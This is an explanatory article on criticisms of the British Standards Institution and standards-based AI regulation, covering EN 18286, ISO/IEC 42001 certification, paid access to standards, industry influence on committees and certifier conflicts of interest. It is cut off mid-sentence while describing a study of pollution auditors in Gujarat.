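# Criticisms of BSI and standards-based approaches to AI safety

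## What BSI does in AI and the case for standards

The British Standards Institution (BSI), founded in 1901, is the United Kingdom's national standards body. A standard is a document in which a committee sets requirements or guidance for a product, a service or the running of an organisation. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. BSI's standards cover subjects as varied as screw threads and toothbrushes, and in recent years it has also helped write standards for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in its group now audit AI developers against such standards and test their systems.

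These documents matter to AI safety because lawmakers lean on them. The European Union's AI Act states many duties in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to standards committees. Most published criticism of that arrangement concerns the European and international standards system and does not mention BSI by name. Some of it fits BSI anyway, because of the part BSI plays in that system, and some does not fit it at all. (Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, also known as BSI, is a different body.)

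### Roles, legal form and income

BSI runs the UK committees that write British Standards and decide how the UK votes on European and international drafts. It also publishes and sells the finished standards. Companies in the group sell services based on these standards, which BSI says include certification, product testing and training. Certification is a statement by an outside auditor that an organisation or product meets a standard.

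BSI has an unusual legal form. It is a company under a Royal Charter of 1929 and has no share capital. It calls itself a "non-profit distributing company", meaning that it puts its profits back into the business. BSI (2024) acknowledges that no statute makes it the national standards body. That status rests on the UK Government and BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which is not legally binding and which either side can end with at least a year's notice. Under the memorandum, BSI is the sole producer of British Standards. It is also the UK member of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, and of their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC.

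Most of BSI's income comes from services. It reported revenue of £748.9 million in its *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*. The division that develops and sells standards earned £85.6 million of that, or about 11%. Assurance Services, which certifies management systems, audits suppliers and runs training, earned £313.9 million (42%). Regulatory Services, which certifies medical devices, other products and AI systems, earned £287.4 million (38%), and consulting earned the remaining £62.0 million. AI is still a minor line of business, which BSI described as growing strongly from "a relatively small base".

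BSI normally covers any loss on its standards work with profit from its commercial businesses, and the government adds an annual grant for work that the market would not pay for. This gives the taxpayer a national standards system cheaply, but it also means that the organisation that writes the rules draws most of its income from checking, training and advising the firms that follow them. The memorandum contains a "ring fence" to stop BSI favouring its commercial services at the expense of its standards work.

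### One standard from request to certificate

EN 18286 shows how the standards system works, because it has passed through every stage up to legal effect. It is the European standard for the quality management system (the documented policies, responsibilities and checks) that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. High-risk AI means AI for uses listed in the Act, such as biometrics or hiring, and AI in certain regulated products.

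Every standard starts with a proposal. According to BSI's *How a standard is created*, the proposer of a standard that originates in Britain must show evidence of need and support from a range of interests before BSI gives the go-ahead. EN 18286 started with a request from the European Commission. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Europeans wrote a new standard because the Commission's AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fully match the final text of the Act.

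A working group of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, wrote the draft. Each country's standards body has a mirror committee that follows such work, comments on drafts and decides the national vote. The British one, ART/1, put the draft out for public comment in the UK at the end of October 2025, the date on BSI's *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence* (2025). Anyone who registers can read and comment on a draft at this stage, and BSI promises that the expert panel will consider every comment. The project's page on BSI's development site shows 27 comments.

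The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). BSI's position in the vote differs from its French or German counterpart's. Since July 2023, CEN and CENELEC have counted the votes twice on any standard the Commission requested, once for all members and once for members from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If the two results differ, the EEA members decide, as CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480* (2023) explains. BSI can therefore vote on an AI Act standard but cannot override the EEA members. Its influence lies earlier, in the drafting groups, where British experts still sit and can still serve as chair.

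After a successful vote, every member must adopt the text unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. CEN-CENELEC (2021) applied this commitment to all categories of member. So the British edition, BS EN 18286:2026, has the same content as the German or the Polish one. BSI announced its publication on 24 July 2026 and sells it through its online shop.

Publication gave the document no special legal standing. That comes only when the Commission cites a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at its request to support an EU law, in the EU's Official Journal. According to a Commission reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to cite it. A company that follows the cited standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means it is presumed to meet the part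 of the law that the standard covers. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The presumption extends only to what EN 18286 covers, which is the company's management system. A company that follows the standard gains no presumption on risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy or cybersecurity, for which JTC 21 was still drafting separate standards in July 2026. An amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed the duties themselves until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

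The last stage is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product or organisation meets the requirements. Sometimes the law requires an outside assessor, and an assessor that a government has designated for this purpose is called a notified body. In other cases a company chooses to buy a certificate to show customers. A careful buyer will ask whether the certifier is accredited, meaning that an authorised body has checked its competence and impartiality. In *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), three members of BSI's certification staff, present certification to EN 18286 as one possible route to presumed conformity. But according to the Commission, the presumption comes from following the cited standard. The certificate is evidence that a company has done so.

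### Why BSI stayed in the European system

The AI Act does not bind Britain, but it binds British firms that sell AI in the EU, and they will work to European standards whether or not anyone from the UK helped to write them. This is the practical reason for BSI to stay in CEN and CENELEC. When they confirmed BSI's membership in November 2021, BSI (2021) added that the UK's post-Brexit system of "designated standards" draws on the same European and international documents. According to BSI's *Written evidence submitted by the British Standards Institution to the Ofcom consultation*, over 85% of the British catalogue now comes from abroad. Leaving would have meant importing much of it with no say in its content.

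The double count has reduced BSI's say in standards for AI law. The UK Government, in its *Explanatory memorandum on EU regulation 105 2012*, judged that the change should not unduly affect BSI, and noted that only about a fifth of European standards come from Commission requests. That judgment seems fair for BSI's work as a whole, but the AI Act standards are all among those the Commission requested.

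### BSI's AI work

Besides its work on EN 18286, BSI ran the UK consultation on ISO/IEC 42001, which closed in early January 2023, and ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI policies, roles and reviews rather than how well any product performs. In 2025 BSI became the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS, the British accreditation body. It also holds Dutch and American accreditation.

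The AI Standards Hub is a partnership of BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (the UK's measurement institute) and the Alan Turing Institute, with government support. It tracks AI standards in development, runs training and tries to recruit newcomers to committee work.

In 2026, BSI sells standards, courses, "pre-certification" checks for firms that are not ready for an audit, certification, and performance testing. In performance testing, unlike the other services, testers examine a model and its data for qualities such as fairness and robustness, using measures partly drawn from ISO and IEC standards. BSI carried out its first such assessments in 2025. It is also preparing to become a notified body under the AI Act.

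### The case for standards

The main argument for standards is that they turn law into something people can check. Article 17 requires a company to have, among other things, procedures for monitoring a system after sale and for reporting serious incidents. Engineers cannot build to a requirement that general, and inspectors cannot easily tell when a company has broken it. A standard breaks the duty into named responsibilities, procedures and records that an auditor can ask to see. In *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), BSI describes "practical, consistent and auditable approaches" that replace ad hoc controls.

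BSI sells the document, so its praise is unsurprising. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, makes the same argument without that financial interest. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomed EN 18286 for translating legal requirements into processes that others can verify, and expected stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. ANEC worked on the text from the beginning, so it is not a detached judge, but its support counts against the idea that only industry wants these standards.

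Another argument for standards is that few ministries employ enough people who know how to validate a dataset or test a model for robustness, whereas a standards committee draws such people from companies, universities and consumer groups. Committee members work unpaid, and BSI has over 12,600 of them across all subjects. Defenders add that the state keeps some authority over the process. Under the memorandum, government representatives on BSI's committees indicate how far a British draft would be acceptable for regulation or public purchasing, both before it goes to consultation and at final approval. In the European case, the Commission orders the standard and decides whether to cite it.

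Standards are also easier to use across borders than statutes. CEN and CENELEC had 34 national members when they confirmed BSI's place, and a firm selling in all those countries can work from one text. BSI calls standards a "passport to trade" and cites a 2022 study by the Centre for Economic and Business Research that attributed 23% of UK economic growth since 2000 to standards. Because that figure covers standards of every kind, it gives some support to the claim about trade and growth but is not evidence that AI standards make AI safer.

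Standards can also help buyers. A hospital or local council buying an AI tool has little means to inspect the supplier's methods. If several suppliers hold an accredited certificate to the same standard, the buyer at least knows that someone asked them all the same questions. BSI points to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where a certificate can qualify a firm to bid for a contract. It also warns that unaccredited certifiers already operate in the AI market.

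BSI has survey evidence that firms need this sort of discipline. In its research on trust in AI, included in its 2025 annual report, 65% of business leaders said AI had brought their organisation tangible benefits, but only 24% had an AI governance programme. In the same research, 54% said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. The report does not give the sample size or the wording of the questions.

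The gap between 65% and 24% is probably too wide to be explained by a somewhat skewed sample alone, so the survey is fair evidence that many firms adopted AI before they set up anything they would call a governance programme. It is weaker evidence that those firms lack controls, since a bank that handles AI under its existing risk rules might well answer no. The 54% measures attitudes to a service that BSI sells, and BSI's comment that the figure underlines "the key role BSI can play" is a sales argument. A case for safety would need evidence that firms with such programmes or certificates have fewer or milder failures than firms without them, which no opinion poll can provide.

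The government and BSI defend standards, but they agree in their memorandum that slow, rigid or outdated standards can hold back innovation, and that committees lacking diversity or expertise can produce weaker standards. Defenders and critics disagree about how badly AI standards suffer from these faults and whether the remedies are good enough. They dispute access, because BSI lets anyone read a draft for free but sells the final text, even when that text has legal effect. Critics also doubt that committees of volunteers, many of them employed by companies, speak for the public. The two sides disagree about what a certificate proves when the auditor has examined an organisation's procedures and not the behaviour of its AI, and about whether a group that both publishes standards and sells certification can be independent. They also disagree about speed, because BSI estimates that a standard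 takes one to four years to write, and AI models change within months.

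## Who can read AI standards and who writes them

### What a reader has to pay

In July 2026, BSI charged £322 for a printed copy of EN 18286 (BSI, *Artificial intelligence. Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The new European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 cost the same (BSI, *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system*, 2026). BSI says this edition has no technical differences from the previous one, which it listed at £208 (BSI, *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system*, 2023). The shop also lists each standard at exactly half price, probably for BSI members.

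EN 18286 was the first standard published in support of the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). An outsider could therefore buy every published standard behind the high-risk rules that month for £322. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The total will rise as JTC 21 finishes its other drafts, and five more standards at the same price would bring it to about £1,900.

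A company that sells AI to hospitals can easily afford such a sum, but the objection is about everyone else. Suppose an applicant rejected by a hiring system suspects discrimination, and the supplier answers that it follows EN 18286. The applicant can read Article 17 of the Act for free, but has to pay to see the detailed requirements that the supplier says it has met. A journalist or a small charity would also have to pay, and copyright would still limit how much of the text they could reproduce for others.

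Standards bodies reply that sales of standards pay for the work. *Is it really all about the money*, a journal article on the 2024 court ruling described below, confirms that the European bodies rely on this income. This argument is weaker for BSI than for most, since its commercial profits normally cover any loss on standards. BSI could probably afford to give away a handful of AI standards. Giving away every European standard with legal effect would cost it much more, and the loss would affect a smaller national body with no large certification business sooner.

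Some public and university libraries also hold British Standards, for readers who can get to one. Anyone who registers with BSI can read drafts. BSI sold a printed draft of EN 18286 for £20, and the Greek standards body put the same draft online, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). But the draft is not the text that gains legal effect. Its scope on BSI's consultation page included the "improvement" of a quality management system, and the published standard's scope omits that word. The change may be trivial, but someone who has only the draft cannot tell what else the committee altered.

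### The court rulings on free access

EU judges have accepted much of the critics' position. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish building dispute over defective stone fill, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because the European Commission requests it and it has legal effects once the Commission cites it. The Commission accepts that the judgment also makes it responsible for monitoring the drafting in detail and checking the final text.

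If these standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, and it refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, traces that interest to legal certainty, openness and the rule of law. It adds that the judgment leaves unclear whether free access means publication in the Official Journal or only a right to request a copy.

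After the ruling, the groups' lawyers predicted "a full reset" of European standardisation, as Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported. CEN and CENELEC stressed that harmonised standards remain under copyright. In a statement in Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), they welcomed the Court's decision not to follow its adviser, the Advocate General, who had proposed denying such standards copyright altogether.

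The reset has not happened, but the European Commission has changed its position. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has cited them, though not before. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October. By its own interpretation, EU citizens and residents can now ask it for a free copy of the standard, which BSI sells for £322.

In December 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the EU's General Court to contest the extension of this principle to their own texts. They have a good deal at stake because CEN and CENELEC adopt many international standards unchanged. According to the case notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (*Case T-631/24*, 2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them before disclosure. They also say it never assessed whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international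 ones, or whether disclosure would harm international relations. The case still appears to be pending.

A judgment of 21 April 2026 has weakened part of their argument. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted to check cigarettes against EU emission limits, which a directive told laboratories to measure by ISO methods. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court held that such standards must be free to consult, and that the EU must pay to create that access where its own legislation imposes obligations by reference to them. This partly answers the worry about funding. The foundation still lost its main point, because it had seen the standards and so could not insist on another method of measurement. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) again emphasised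 that the judgment did not affect copyright.

None of this obliges BSI to provide standards for free in Britain. The duty to disclose falls on the Commission under EU law, and British courts have not had to follow new rulings of the Court since the end of 2020. EN 18286 has no special legal effect in the UK, so the complaint that people must pay to read the law does not apply there, though it does apply to British firms that sell high-risk AI in the EU. The Commission may send these firms a free copy of the standard, but those without a base in the EU have no right to one.

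### Who sits on the committees

Free access to a finished standard comes too late for people who wanted to influence it. Outsiders also struggle to find out who did influence it, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and they tell participants in their code of conduct not to identify one another when repeating what they heard in meetings.

The best-known attempt to fill the gap is *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others named in colleagues' posts and a few from conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

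The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the membership at more than 200, so the researchers' list missed more than a quarter of the members. They also couldn't confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some groups report their membership more readily than others. That seems too confident, since a consultant can win clients by advertising committee work, while a civil servant gains little from doing so.

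The European Commission has given different accounts of who writes the standards. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry made up the majority and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. A year later it cited a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half the experts.

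The two counts may differ because the membership changed, or mainly because they classify consultants differently. Corporations alone account for 38% of the 143 names on the Observatory's list, so counting consultants as independents can produce a non-industry majority. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check how it classified people or how many answered.

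The criticism of BSI itself rests on firmer evidence than the LinkedIn sample, because BSI is one of the few national bodies that publish who takes part in their AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 89 members. More than half came from industry, and a quarter of all members came from large companies, including Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. One in five was an academic. Two members, about 2%, came from civil society, compared with 4% on the French committee. The count is almost two years old, so the membership may have changed.

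### How companies gain weight

A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them and put its staff or consultants on several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries voice much the same view before realising that "they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described similar scenes on the record. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly, which makes such links harder to spot.

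BSI's committee is one place where this can happen, because the same multinationals sit on it. Votes are not double counted in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves or their employers and the chair looks for consensus. But several colleagues in a group who agree can make a minority view look widely shared.

Time matters at least as much. Participants usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and one non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to the documents. An officer on a national AI committee, in a country the report does not identify, estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. If that is typical, a company that pays one employee to draft full time may have more influence than a dozen members who attend when they can.

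Drafting also favours participants who bring existing text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standards work, explained that a project often begins with an open call for contributions. Companies can submit their internal policies, and the closer the final standard is to those policies, the less they have to change. International texts give them another advantage. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 had in development closely resembled ISO/IEC documents. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those documents, and six worked for companies.

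EU law gives civil society some counterweight by recognising four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work, and the EU helps to fund them. According to the European Commission, the consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but that money has to cover standards on every subject. Neither has a vote, and neither has an automatic seat at ISO or IEC, where much of the early text originates. However, the trade unions lead JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the standard on risk management. Small firms are also part of industry, but their interests often differ from those of large companies such as Microsoft.

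### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286, the European quality management standard for AI, would probably not exist if numbers and a head start always decided the outcome. When JTC 21 took up the standard, large technology companies pressed it to use ISO/IEC 42001 instead, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee and spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory. The companies had a head start because the international text was ready and the Microsoft employee who had edited it was also JTC 21's editor for the European standard.

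They lost the argument, which held up the work for more than a year. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. The committee finally agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and depart from the rest, which produced a separate European standard.

The Commission's power over citation probably mattered more than the balance of opinion in the committee. It had concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 used a different concept of risk from the Act and could not satisfy Article 17. Companies that wanted a presumption of conformity therefore had little to gain from winning the argument in committee. The episode is good evidence that corporate backing is not enough to get a text through when the Commission has said it will not accept it. It is much weaker evidence about corporate influence over the many smaller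 choices in a draft on which the Commission takes no position.

In 2026 CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard after all, with no changes to its requirements, and BSI now sells it alongside EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 lacks the legal role its supporters wanted, but companies can still buy certification to it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Commission defends industry's role in writing AI standards because turning legal duties into technical specifications requires people who build AI systems, and because companies are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI. That is a fair objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but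 not to publishing the names of experts and their employers, which would exclude nobody.

The Commission's answer on publication was weaker. It said it did not hold the information, because the platform it shares with CEN and CENELEC shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. It also argued that minutes and working papers are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) that the Court has not settled that point.

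Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from the Observatory, and decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. The evidence for this was reasonable, since seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all its drafts in February 2025 and sent back a list of problems.

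Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, and suggested several ways to do so. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) led with that request. The Observatory failed to establish that the Commission had broken the rules of good administration, but it received some support for its complaint about secrecy. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the inquiry covered only the Commission's conduct, with no finding about CEN, CENELEC or BSI.

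### Common specifications

Even with more openness, private committees would still decide some questions that look political. For example, the Act requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", so somebody has to decide how much bias a hiring tool may show before it fails that test. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that leaving technical detail to standards has advantages, but that decisions about fundamental rights should not go to private organisations.

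The researchers Yeung and Shaw propose that the Commission write "common specifications" for contested matters of this kind. The Commission adopts these technical rules itself under Article 41 of the Act, and following them brings the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. They would address both complaints in this section, since the Commission would publish them for free and have to defend them in public. British experts would lose their seats in JTC 21, and BSI would have no text to sell.

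The Commission would still need engineers to tell it what a test can measure, and many of them would come from the same companies. The Act also treats common specifications as a fallback for when standards are late or inadequate, for instance because they deal poorly with fundamental rights. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, although it was worried about delays and was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if a finished standard failed its assessment. EN 18286 passed, but the questions about acceptable risk and bias belong mostly to the separate standards on risk management and data governance.

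## What a certificate proves and whether its issuer is independent

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an auditor examined how a supplier runs its AI work. It doesn't necessarily mean that anybody tested the supplier's AI tools. Most people who depend on an AI standard will never read it, and a hospital buying an AI tool is more likely to see the supplier's certificate and assume that somebody has tested the tool.

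### What happens in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit

The company first chooses the certificate's scope, meaning what it will cover, and can choose narrowly. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the "organisation" in the standard may be a single department of a larger one. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hired the American certifier Schellman, and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refer customers to the certificate for a list of the services it covers.

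The company must then consider 38 controls, on matters such as impact assessment, data management and the life cycle of AI systems, but does not have to apply them all. According to ISO Quality Services' *ISO 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)*, it records its choices in a "Statement of Applicability" and justifies each omission.

The audit has two stages, which Sigman (2025) describes in *ISO 42001* from experience as an auditor at Schellman. In the first, which lasts a day or two, the auditor reads policies and other documents to see whether the management system is ready for a full audit. In the second, which usually lasts one to three weeks, auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that the company does what its documents describe. Once the company has dealt with any failings, it receives a certificate valid for three years. In the second and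 third years, auditors return for a shorter check of only a sample of the controls. These stages come from the general rules for certifiers, so BSI's audits follow the same pattern.

An auditor looks for evidence that a company follows its stated procedures. If the company claims to review every model before release, the auditor can ask for the records of those reviews. But the auditor does not rerun the tests or decide whether the model was good enough to release.

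Auditdata (2026), which makes software for hearing clinics, has published its certificate. It covers the use of AI in consulting, in internal processes, and to support the development, operation and improvement of the company's products. The certificate sets no level of accuracy that a product must reach and expressly does not authorise the company to label its products. A clinic would need the Statement of Applicability of 12 March 2026 to learn which controls apply. The certifier made its decision on 9 April, a week after the last day on site, and has a year from that decision to carry out the next check.

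Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also hold these certificates. Anthropic called its certificate a milestone in its work on safety and security. That is reasonable for an outside check on how the company organises this work, but the certificate is not a finding about how its models behave.

### What EN 18286 adds

Naderi and colleagues, from BSI's certification staff, drew the same distinction in a webinar on 21 July 2026. They explained that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor asks whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while an EN 18286 auditor asks whether a provider's management system makes each AI system comply with the AI Act throughout that system's life. In their comparison, EN 18286 covers reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities, both required by Article 17 of the Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers neither. EN 18286 also ties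 evidence to individual systems. If a company sells one tool for hiring and another for credit scoring, an auditor can ask for the design, testing and incident records of each.

The two standards also differ in whose interests count. Under EN 18286, quality means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, so the interests of a rejected job applicant count as well as those of the employer who bought the hiring tool.

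The European Commission's objection to the concept of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 rests on a similar difference. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company normally weighs against its own objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects a few qualified women might pose a small risk to its maker's objectives but a serious one to the women. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on individuals and society, but it leaves them considerable freedom to decide which effects to accept.

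Naderi and colleagues stated that EN 18286 is neither a product conformity assessment procedure nor a risk management system. A certificate would show that a company had procedures for validating each system and kept the results. Judging whether those results were good enough requires the separate standards on accuracy, data and risk, or an examination of the system itself.

They also considered companies that provide no high-risk AI but might want the certificate anyway. By their count, an auditor could fully assess such a company against only about 47% of the clauses. Another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% would not apply. They warned that unless the company declares what it is measuring itself against, the certified "quality" "collapses toward an empty statement".

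### Whether certified companies do better

Defenders of management standards reply that good processes make safe products more likely. A company that makes someone responsible for failures, records them and reviews them should catch more faults than one that does not. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared failures at AI companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The closest evidence comes from older standards.

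The most encouraging result concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury figures for American workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared changes in their injuries. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

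BSI's *Prioritizing people* uses this finding to promote certification, and Bureau Veritas, itself a certifier, reports that the researchers got their certification records from an association of certifiers. But the injury figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, not the industry. A bigger doubt is that firms seeking certification may also have been changing in other ways, for example because a new manager cared more about safety, and matching cannot fully rule this out. Spanish data also show a much weaker link between the same standard and accident rates.

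Viswanathan and colleagues also found that the American workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. A certificate can therefore help a buyer pick a safer supplier, whether or not certification made the supplier safer. But the finding doesn't support making certification compulsory, because a law would also cover firms that would never have volunteered.

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, performed no better on the environment overall than uncertified ones. Only the certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better. Aravind and Christmann argue that some firms obtain the certificate for their reputation and do too little of the work behind it. A customer could not identify these firms by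 comparing certificates.

So a management standard can reduce harm, but a certificate is an unreliable sign that a firm has taken the steps that reduce it. The benefit is probably smaller for AI than for workplace safety, because a management system can only correct failures that someone notices. An employer knows when a machine has injured a worker, and has to record it. But when a biased model rejects an applicant, the applicant and the company that built the model may never find out why.

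### BSI's move into testing

BSI itself has argued that AI needs more than an audit of procedures. One of its representatives told AI Magazine (2024) that assurance for traditional medical devices comes largely from design and management practices, but AI requires scrutiny of the data and algorithms. BSI partnered with Citadel AI, which makes software for auditing algorithms, and began offering tests.

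In an earlier version of the service, a client told BSI how well its system performed and, if the tests confirmed the figures, received a letter saying they were correct. Such a letter protects a buyer from false claims but does not show that the performance is adequate. A scanner that misses one tumour in ten could receive a letter if the client reported that rate accurately.

BSI's *About AI Performance* presents the current service as "independent verification" of how models and systems perform. One client is Corsight, a facial recognition company that already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*, BSI ran controlled tests on datasets, checked for bias and examined how the system coped with degraded data. This largely answers the complaint that assessors never look at the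 AI. A police force considering the system would still need to know which faces the test data contained and what error rate BSI treated as a pass.

In October 2026 BSI also launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026), the international guidance on designing such schemes for AI systems, was still a draft, open for comment until 3 November. Until certifiers agree on such a framework, two of them could sell "fairness" tests that measure quite different things.

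### Writing a standard and selling certificates to it

Even a good test is worth less if the tester has a reason to favour one result. BSI has two conflicts of interest. One arises only in organisations that, like BSI, help write standards and also sell certification against them.

For example, BSI credited its own experts and those of other national bodies with leading the work on EN 18286 (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, press release, 23 July 2026). BSI also sells the standard and offers training and certification. In March, BSI (2026) announced temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council to assess biometric AI under the EU AI Act. The accreditation covers systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them by physical or behavioural traits.

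The worry is that an organisation that earns most of its money from services built on standards will want more standards that call for audits, written to suit auditors. Several things make it hard for BSI to act on this. Outside experts write the text, and those BSI appoints sit beside experts from other countries. Small Business Standards, whose members have little reason to want expensive audits, chairs the working group for EN 18286. BSI's rivals can also sell certificates to the same standard. The German testing company DEKRA holds accreditation for biometric AI from the same Dutch council, and DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* describes it as the first laboratory to gain such accreditation under the Act.

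Competition stops BSI from keeping the benefit to itself, but all certifiers still have an interest in selling more audits. BSI says that certification bodies helped write EN 18286.

BSI's assessors have a reason to want fewer standards for biometric AI. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of biometric AI may assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards covering the Act's technical requirements. If those standards do not exist, it must use a notified body. Missing standards therefore create compulsory work for assessors, which BSI's committees would reduce by finishing the drafts.

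BSI's commercial interest is easier to see in its marketing than in the text of the standard. Its July press release described EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity" with the AI Act. No company could benefit from that presumption until the Commission cited the standard on 14 October, almost twelve weeks later. BSI's staff knew the standard had not yet been cited, because Naderi and colleagues had told their audience so two days before the release. The error probably did little damage, since the duties do not apply until December 2027. But anyone who bought the standard because of that claim was paying for a legal benefit that the Commission could still have refused.

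The webinar contained a worse mistake. A slide advertising BSI's testing service said that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI in the EU would need a third-party conformity assessment. Article 43 requires one only for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, whose own legislation already requires one. Providers of AI for hiring, education or credit scoring assess their own systems. Deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority, have no duty to undergo a conformity assessment. The slide exaggerated the need for the kind of service it advertised, and small firms are likely to believe what a national standards body tells them.

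### Being paid by the client

BSI's other conflict of interest is one that every commercial certifier has. The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. The AI Act does not change this, because providers can usually choose their notified body.

The best evidence on what such an arrangement can do comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants continued to hire their own auditors. The other half were randomly assigned auditors, who received a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated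 a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year their pay depended on their accuracy.

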